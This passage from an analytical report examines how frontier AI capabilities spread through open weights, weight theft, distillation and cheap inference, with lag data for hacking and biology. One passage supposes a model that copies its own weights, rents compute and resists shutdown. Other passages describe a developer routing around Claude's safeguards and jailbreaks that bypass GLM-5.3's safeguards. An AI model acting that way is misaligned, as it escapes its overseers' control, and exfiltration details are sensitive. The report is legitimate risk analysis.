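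Their own check against real models gave mixed results. Among models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best had been quickly catching up with the best at any price on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they used model size as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to be steady or growing. The size comparison is more relevant to who can build a large model, because the prices come from companies that can already train large models and sell access cheaply, but it relies on weaker data.

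### How long the gap takes to close

A proof that a gap eventually closes doesn't establish when it will close. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's measure of task length, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. They assume that the length of task a leading model can complete doubles every seven months, and that a follower who was level with GPT-4 follows the same path at 55% of the speed. Under these assumptions, the gap in success rates on four-hour tasks is widest around the start of 2028, when the leader succeeds about 85% of the time and the follower about 38%. The gap doesn't fall below five percentage points until 2034.

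Task lengths have been doubling faster than that, so the leader is ahead of this schedule. Whether the follower is also ahead depends on how much of the faster progress is shared. The gap also takes longer to close on longer tasks. On one-hour tasks it would fall below five points about two years sooner, in 2032. Only the leaders would therefore have dangerous capabilities that require weeks of independent work for much longer than those that require an hour, though both gaps eventually close.

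All these waits are for followers who train their own models. Gundlach and colleagues also considered users with a fixed budget for running models that others have trained. On a cautious estimate, the cost of running a model of given ability falls about 9-fold a year. A user who can afford to run a model ten times as large benefits from roughly a hundred times as much training compute, because developers normally increase the amount of training text along with the size of the model. On this account, such users catch up far sooner, and they are limited by the best model that anyone makes available to them.

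## Getting a model without building it

A follower can avoid most of the wait for cheaper training by using a model someone else has trained. It can download published weights, steal private ones, or train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. If any of these methods works for a dangerous model, it refutes the third premise, that nobody can get the capability without the scarce inputs.

### Published weights

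In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights within eleven days. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest of any known open-weight model, and puts it just behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on many benchmarks. Those benchmarks may overstate its quality. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes Moonshot as admitting "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with those two models. Still, anyone who downloads K3 gets a stronger model than any that existed a year earlier, without paying to train it.

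Some companies have commercial reasons to give away models that were expensive to build. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that open weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own computing infrastructure and help Moonshot compete with American companies that keep their weights private. Moonshot has far fewer chips than those companies, but cloud providers anywhere can run K3 on their own chips. Other developers have different reasons. Nvidia, for instance, sells more chips when more people have models to run, whoever made them.

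A developer can't take back a release, because deleting the file from its own page doesn't remove the copies other people have downloaded. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop further spread if a developer had shared the weights with only a small group, though they would find it extremely hard to check that nobody in the group had made another copy. People who have the weights can also train away a model's safeguards, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* adds that nobody may be watching how they use it.

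Downloading a model saves the fixed cost of research, but Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that users still have to pay for inference. A company with millions of customers may therefore save less than it expects, while a group that wants a model for one purpose avoids nearly all of the cost.

The third premise fails most clearly when a model is released openly. Once an open-weight model has a dangerous capability, the cost of training no longer prevents anyone from getting that capability. The premise can still hold for capabilities that only closed models have, and the best open models are some months behind the closed ones.

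### Stolen weights

At four bits per weight, K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, a little more than the other leading open models. Closed models are probably roughly similar in size. Copying a terabyte over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second takes a little over two hours.

The size of the file gives defenders one advantage. In 2025 Anthropic described limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. At ten megabits a second, a terabyte would take nine days to copy out, long enough for someone to notice. A thief could compress the file first, the subject of *Aggressive compression enables LLM weight theft* (Brown and colleagues, 2026), which Barnett cites. Reducing it to a quarter of its size would cut the time to just over two days.

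The standard guide to the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study for the research institute RAND by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each would probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
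| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or hostile insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operation by a leading intelligence agency | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

By comparison, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $140 million. If a developer is only at level 3, an intelligence agency could probably steal the model for less than a tenth of that. If the developer were at level 5, a theft might cost more than the run, though still less than the research behind it. Nevo and colleagues thought no developer could reach level 5 at the time, because some of the security technology it required did not yet exist.

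The best-known leaks of model weights came from people the developers had trusted with a copy, not from theft by an intelligence agency. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted the files for anyone to download. A year later an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that Mistral had shared for early access.

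Other thieves have taken information about how to build AI. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied discussions of its technology, but reportedly did not reach the systems that held its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. These cases show that both outsiders and insiders have got past leading developers' defences. They are weak evidence about how often anyone steals weights, since a competent spy agency would leave no sign and the victim might keep quiet.

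A thief gets one version of the model, but not the developer's next version or the staff who could build it. The thief also needs chips to run the model, and has good reason to keep the copy secret, because publishing it would reveal the theft and give rivals the same model. Theft by a state would therefore give only one more actor access at first, whereas a public leak like LLaMA's gives access to anyone with the chips to run the model.

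Developers also worry that people inside the company will steal a model's weights. The company itself could take them too. Barnett points out that if governments ordered a developer to lock its weights inside secure hardware, the developer could get them out much more easily than an outsider could. He also considers a model that could copy its own weights to other servers, rent computing power and adapt to attempts to shut it down. If such a model were dangerous and got loose, stopping it might take measures as extreme as disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet, and even those might fail.

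### How a model learns from another's answers

Distillation is slower than copying a file, but the follower needs only the stronger model's answers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the word to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in which a "student" model learns to match all the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns. For each token, the student's loss is

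loss = −Σ q(v) × log₂ p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Here q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. If the teacher gives "grey" 60% and "blue" 30% as the next word after "the sky was", the student learns that both are reasonable and that "grey" is twice as likely. Ordinary text would show it only the word the writer chose.

A company that sells access to its model usually returns only the text, so the student trains to predict the teacher's tokens, with the same loss as in pretraining. The text carries less information per token than the teacher's token probabilities would, but it can be much more useful than a web page, especially if it includes the teacher's working. Worked solutions to hard problems show the student which steps to try and when to check for mistakes, while it may learn little about solving the next problem from correct answers alone.

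Worked solutions also help reinforcement learning get started, since a model learns nothing from tasks that it always fails. A student that has first copied some of the teacher's solutions may succeed often enough to learn from practice. The teacher can also write tasks and grade answers, which developers otherwise pay contractors to do.

A model can gain only so much by copying another model's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which small open models were trained on ChatGPT's answers. They picked up its confident style, but increasing the training data to 150 million tokens barely improved the ability of a model with 13 billion parameters. Starting from a better pretrained model helped more. The experiment used short answers from an early chatbot, so it is weaker evidence about long worked solutions, but a model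 still needs a good deal of ability before it can learn much from those.

The cost is modest for a group that already has a suitable pretrained model. Suppose it collects a million worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each and trains a model with 29 billion parameters on them once:

6 × (2.9 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

The eight-chip server could do that in about a week, for roughly $2,500 in rent. The teacher's output would cost $250,000 at an assumed $25 per million tokens, a hundred times as much. The result would be a small model that does better on the kinds of problems in the collection, but not a copy of the teacher.

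### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The developers mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

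Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers. By then the company had identified further campaigns by seven developers, and it gave totals for five of them.

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
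| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The other two, SenseTime and MiniMax, got at least some of their material from services that resell access to Claude. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations, and MiniMax apparently set up its own reseller.

These totals count exchanges, not training examples. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek had quietly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers its answers. Anthropic found that Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training, but it is unclear how many it used. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. At an assumed five cents each, even all 151 million of Alibaba's exchanges would have cost about $7.6 million, roughly a twentieth of the price of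 a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

Anthropic also described the effect but published no figures. It found in its own experiments that distillation can greatly improve a student's reasoning and coding with fewer exchanges than these developers had collected. A student can also become more useful for biological or cyber attacks even when the exchanges contain little about either, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over. If this is right, a developer that blocks dangerous questions can still pass on part of the dangerous ability through harmless ones. The size of that part matters a lot, but outsiders can't check it.

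In one case, a developer tried to distill a dangerous skill. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu built hacking exercises from public records of software flaws and tried to have Fable solve them. Fable's safeguards got in the way, so Zhipu switched to a model from another American developer and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the results. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is available to the general public. Keeping a model from the public therefore protects it from distillation as well as ordinary misuse, but the developer loses the revenue that a public release would have earned.

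The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made a broader accusation on 8 September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and consider DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the value of the data.

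Some of the evidence against DeepSeek doesn't fit the release dates of its models. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train V3 and R1, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 the next month, before most of those twelve existed. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1 sold under the same names. If so, the list is weak evidence about what the original V3 cost, though DeepSeek could still have used older models such as GPT-4o.

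In July, China's Ministry of Commerce responded to earlier accusations about Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), it said the charges lacked any actual evidence and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models follow American ones too closely, and are in some cases too good, for distillation to explain them. Associated Press (2026) reported that after the September advisory, the ministry called the claims groundless, described distillation as common practice and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

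In June, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked Alibaba for comment for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, their article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, but Alibaba had not responded. They quoted Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime in its distillation claims too.

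The ministry is right that American developers also train on text from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American developer Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the post-training of its model Inkling. This was lawful because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI forbid the equivalent use of their models. That difference matters legally, but it matters less to the spread of a capability, since a skill taken from Claude without permission could reach anyone through a Chinese open-weight model.

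### How much of Chinese progress it explains

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, thinks people exaggerate the effect of distillation. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says developers mainly use it to give a model its first examples of how to reason, particularly in a subject that is new to them. These sets of examples have typically contained about a million prompts. Developers then need a long process of filtering, further training and reinforcement learning before the model comes near GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. He expects distillation to contribute less as reinforcement learning contributes more of the final performance.

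Lambert also finds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Researchers on two leading open projects had trouble improving their results by switching to stronger models, and a smaller, unexpected model sometimes worked better as a teacher. If so, a follower may lose little by not having access to the newest Claude.

The agencies believe that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3, but Lambert thinks the two models came out too close together for Fable to have had much effect. Moonshot could settle the matter by describing its training data, but it has little reason to.

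The compute figures support Lambert on one point, that distillation did not save DeepSeek the cost of pretraining. V3's post-training took less than 0.2% of its chip-hours, and a few billion tokens from another company's model would be less than a thousandth of its pretraining text. Distillation could still have saved much of the work that chip-hours don't measure, such as writing examples, designing tasks and finding out which kind of reasoning to reward.

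Some labs may also distill because they lack good data. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers such as Moonshot do it because they don't have the usage records that large internet companies have. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any big company distilling at that time. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba and Xiaomi, both of which have plenty of users, so a lack of data can't be the whole explanation.

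SCSP, a Washington think tank, is worried about distillation, but its paper *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* concedes that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of distillation from progress Chinese engineers made themselves. The evidence for heavy use of distillation is now strong, at least if one trusts Anthropic's records, but the evidence that it is the core of Chinese development is much weaker. DeepSeek's efficient model design and training methods came from engineering that Claude's text could not have supplied.

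A better test of how much distillation matters may come soon. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If other American developers do the same and Chinese models keep improving at the old rate through 2027, distillation can't have mattered very much. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because a shortage of chips could also cause one.

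Distillation also leaves a follower dependent on others' discoveries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* observes that many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models, came from the companies with the most compute. A student model can learn to reason from a teacher model's text only after someone has built a teacher that reasons. This dependence offers little reassurance about the spread of a dangerous capability, since a follower needs only the capabilities the leader had a year earlier.

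### What it takes to run a model

However a group gets a model's weights, it needs enough memory to hold them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so K3's 1.4 terabytes would fill about 18 of them and leave almost no room for the text the model is working on. Three servers of eight H100s each would be enough, and at $2 per chip-hour they rent for $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year. Eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips also have enough memory, and at the $5 per chip-hour assumed earlier they would cost about $350,000 a year.

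A group that needs K3 for a month could rent the three older servers for about $35,000. An analyst quoted by Morningstar puts the cost far higher, saying that K3 needs racks of newer chips to run well, at $4 million to $6 million per rack. Such a rack typically holds 72 chips, and companies buy it to serve many customers quickly. A small model that a group might distil for itself would fit on one chip.

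The three servers can also do more than one thing at a time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's technical description, shows that K3 uses only 18 of its 898 experts in each layer for any one token. That suggests roughly 70 billion active weights, counting the parts that every token uses. Each weight takes two operations, and K3 writes about 62 tokens a second, so one conversation needs

2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 62 ≈ 9 × 10¹² FLOP a second

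This is about a fortieth of what one H100 can usefully do in training, so in principle 24 H100s could sustain roughly 1,100 conversations at once. Generating text uses a chip's computing power much less efficiently than training does, because the chip spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory. Even at a tenth of that number, the group would have about 110 copies of K3 working around the clock, for 44 cents an hour each.

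The same servers could run a teacher model. They would generate the ten billion tokens in the distillation example in about 17 days, for about $20,000 instead of $250,000, and no developer could cut off access.

A small group falls behind on problems that need long reasoning. If a hard problem takes a billion tokens of attempts, the three servers would finish in less than two days. If it takes a trillion, they would need more than four and a half years, while a developer that set aside 100,000 H100s would need about ten hours. Barnett makes a similar point about models that become dangerous only with a great deal of inference, since that much inference may be possible only on clusters large enough for a government to monitor.

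### Harms that need one copy and harms that need many

Some misuse needs only one conversation with a model. A person who wants help with the difficult steps of making a biological weapon asks questions one at a time and then spends weeks in a laboratory, so running more copies of the model would hardly speed up the work. The same is true of writing a piece of malicious software or planning a single attack. Once the weights are available, the cost of inference gives almost no protection against these harms.

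Many computer crimes also need few copies of a model. In the cases that Anthropic investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, individuals ran campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have required a skilled team. In one case, a criminal used AI agents for nearly all the work and collected over 2,100 sets of login credentials from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. These people used Claude through accounts that Anthropic could close, which would not have been possible if they had been running a downloaded model.

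Even large-scale fraud can take little computing. Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people and wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or about two a second. If a message averages 50 tokens, two of the 110 copies of K3 could write them all. Reading the earlier conversation before each reply would take more computing than writing the reply, but the three servers could probably manage that too. The operators also had to recruit real people for video calls, handle payments and get the apps past Apple's and Google's reviewers, and more chips would not make those tasks easier.

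Watching a whole population takes more chips. If a government wanted a model like K3 to read 1,000 words a day from each of a billion people, it would need about 5,300 H100s to process roughly 1.3 trillion tokens daily. A criminal gang could not afford that, but many states could. Using a smaller model to pick out messages for K3 to read would considerably reduce the number of H100s needed.

The side running more copies of a model also has an advantage when an attacker faces a well-equipped defender. An attacker with 110 copies can search a few programs for unknown flaws, while a large developer or government can have a million copies search everything it depends on and start fixing the flaws they find.

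Replacing a large part of a country's workforce, or running AI research faster than the leading developers, would require the most copies. A group that stole the best model in the world and ran it on 24 chips would have an excellent research assistant but very little computing power to test the model's ideas. A state with 100,000 chips would be in a much stronger position after the same theft, because it could use the model to help build the next one.

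## How long dangerous capabilities have stayed with a few developers

A group that can't train a frontier model can wait for somebody to publish an equally good one. The lag is the time between when a frontier developer first has a capability and when a given wider group has it. For open-weight models, most lags that researchers have measured since 2024 are between two and ten months.

### General ability

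The simplest method is to match dates. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date each model's weights became public with the date a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well. The scores come from an index by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind at that point |
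|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on this index, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the same comparison gave 93 days, because another 29 days had passed and nobody had published a better open model. A lag measured on release day is therefore the shortest it will be. Over a longer period,

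average lag ≈ lag at release + half the time between releases

K3.1 Pro came out about 100 days after K3. If open models always arrived 64 days behind and 100 days apart, the average lag would be about 114 days, or nearly four months.

Epoch AI found a similar gap using its own capabilities index. Since January 2026, open models have trailed the leaders by four months on average, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had put the average at around three months. Open models improved a lot over that period, but they don't seem to have gained on the leaders.

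Most of the best open models are far too large for a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI looked at models that fit on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. The best of them matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier on general tests, mainly of knowledge and reasoning. Epoch warns that tuning for benchmarks may make the lag look somewhat shorter than it is.

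### Hacking

The lag in hacking has been longer. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as web security and cryptography, which range from beginners' exercises to problems for people with ten years' experience. The second uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that the model has to break into and move through. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and involves a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

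Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the two models similar at hacking. But on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from the previous November. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern more strongly. It matched Opus 4.5 on short tasks but did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when new. Followers seem to be further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, though AISI has few ranges and treats them as weaker evidence.

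The lag in months became shorter, but the leaders were also improving faster. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and cut that to 4.7 months in February 2026. If this describes the length of task a model can manage, then

leader's task length ÷ follower's = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

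At the slower pace, a lag of six to ten months means the leader could manage tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models could. At the faster pace, a lag of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The shorter lag therefore didn't narrow the gap in what the models could do.

An attacker can make up some of the difference by trying more often, though extra attempts don't help much when they all fail at the same step. An attempt at a range cost AISI about $85 with either Opus model. At advertised prices, it would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, or about 70 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one with Opus.

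### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it was so good at hacking. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic's previous public model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands, and it could also write exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. Anthropic gave access to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations so they could repair their own software first. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. Its hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and independent work, which are skills every leading developer wants its models to have.

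Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks test exploit writing. Epoch is less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, because the companies using it were also spending far more on looking for them. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

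No other developer had a public model quite as good, but OpenAI was close behind. Its GPT-5.5 also came out in April, about three months ahead of the trend on Epoch's index, so two companies had something like this ability within weeks. The open-weight developers took longer. In June, their best model was still at about the level of Opus 4.6. That month, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interpreted a warning from the Five Eyes security agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as accepting that nobody could keep such abilities in safe hands for long.

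NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the British and American institutes ran together in July. K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). K3 was only about three months behind in general ability, so a general index can be a poor guide to one dangerous skill.

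Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Zhipu had published two comparisons with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
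|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Crash a program, given a description of a flaw in it | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |

The first result is weak evidence that the two were level, because Epoch AI suspects the best models had already reached the highest score CyberGym allows. GLM-5.3 was well behind on ExploitBench, which can still distinguish between strong models.

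Experts disagree about whether GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Using simple techniques, they got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.3, but Nathan Lambert, who has often argued that people exaggerate the risks of open models, also thinks GLM-5.3 reached that level. A less favourable result in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier at hacking. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview came out.

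The next, stronger candidate was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models directly on new ranges with better defences than the old ones. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither finished the most difficult range, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both completed.

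Ten attempts are too few to show that the models are equal. The true success rate could be from about 11% to 60% for Kimi and from 6% to 51% for Mythos 5. The simulated networks also had no human defenders, so success there doesn't mean either model could get into a well-defended company. Still, Kimi refused nothing, and each successful attack cost about $42. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights. If so, the reduction wasn't enough to make Kimi score below Mythos 5 in these tests.

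GLM-5.3's weights came out in late August, a little under five months after Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro's came out 211 days after Mythos Preview, and it seems to match Mythos 5, which is slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. The hacking ability that Anthropic restricted in April therefore took between about five and seven months to reach anyone with enough chips to run a downloaded model. Mythos 5 came out 148 days, or about five months, before K3.1 Pro.

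Neither follower had to pretrain a new model to reach that level. *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu's description of the model, says it has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, which more than doubled its scores on exploit benchmarks. K3.1 Pro appears to have the same base as K3. Zhipu calls the hacking skill emergent and says it developed faster than expected, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's evidence that Zhipu had been building hacking exercises before the release. Either way, anyone could download GLM-5.2 in June, and a company with good practice tasks and perhaps tens of millions of dollars for reinforcement learning could have tried similar post-training.

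Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's source code is public, so outsiders can see a fix before users receive the update. In one of the attacks, visiting a website was enough to give the attacker access to files on the user's computer, though an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site.

People dispute how much harm has followed. In early October Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 had been public for a month and little had changed. A wave of serious flaws in widely used software then came to light, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by the claim but is now nervous about it, and expects something more like a speeding up of existing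 trouble than a sudden change. The number of disclosed flaws can't settle the dispute, because it rises whether defenders or attackers find them.

A gaming card can't yet run either of these models. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so at four bits each it takes up 160 gigabytes, and an RTX 5090 has 32. It would fit, but run slowly, on a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, which Apple sold in 2025 for about $10,000. If the lag of 6 to 12 months for gaming cards applied to hacking, a model running on one card would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. That estimate may be too early, because small models tend to be weakest at the long, independent work that an attack on a network requires.

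### Biology

Measurements of biological risk are much more limited. Nobody can safely test a model by having it help make a dangerous virus, so testers mostly use written questions and planning tasks.

In August 2025 OpenAI was about to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models. People with the weights can retrain a model, so testing it as released would not show the worst they could do with it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. For biology, they trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and gave it a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string.

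The retrained gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology. OpenAI took these results as a reason to release the model. The comparison with o3 is more useful, because each new open model could be only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total danger kept growing.

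Both comparisons are now out of date. By mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had begun adding extra safeguards to their newest closed models, because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. About a year later the non-profit SaferAI tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and that it refused none of them. An open-weight model has therefore probably passed the level at which the closed developers started taking precautions.

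Success on written tasks may not carry over to a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks like those involved in building a virus, randomly assigning them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and about 7% of the internet-only group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The models were about as old as o3, so the trial gives some reassurance about gpt-oss but much less about the open models of late 2026.

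### Specialised biology models

Models trained on proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text also matter in biology, and they need far less compute than general models. The table uses published model sizes, the rule of six for the two versions of Evo 2, and the same eight-chip server as before.

| Model | What it does | Training compute | Time on one server |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Predicts the shape of a protein | about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 11 days |
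| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters (2025) | Predicts and writes DNA | about 10²³ FLOP | 1 year |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters (2025) | Predicts and writes DNA | about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 22 years |

Renting the chips to train even the largest model would cost only about $3 million. Nobody needs to do so, because the Arc Institute, the American non-profit that led the work on Evo 2, published the weights.

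These models can do things nobody could do a few years ago. In September 2025, a team at Arc and Stanford University used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300, and 16 worked. Such viruses could become treatments for antibiotic-resistant infections. They don't infect people, and their genomes are among the simplest known, so the result doesn't show that a model could design a human virus.

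Arc left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data as a precaution. Black and colleagues (2025) showed that others could restore some of the lost ability by training the published model further on data from such viruses. On one test with practical relevance, though, the retrained model did only slightly better than guessing.

A design tool can also weaken an existing defence. Companies that make DNA to order check orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported that free protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins in ways that the screening software often missed. An update to the software then caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

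Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, argued in 2023 that chatbots and biological design tools create different risks. A chatbot can let more people do what experts already can, while a design tool may let experts do something worse than before. On this account, a trained virologist with a design tool doesn't need a frontier model to be dangerous, so the high cost of training one gives no protection. A novice with the same tool wouldn't know how to use the string of letters it produces.

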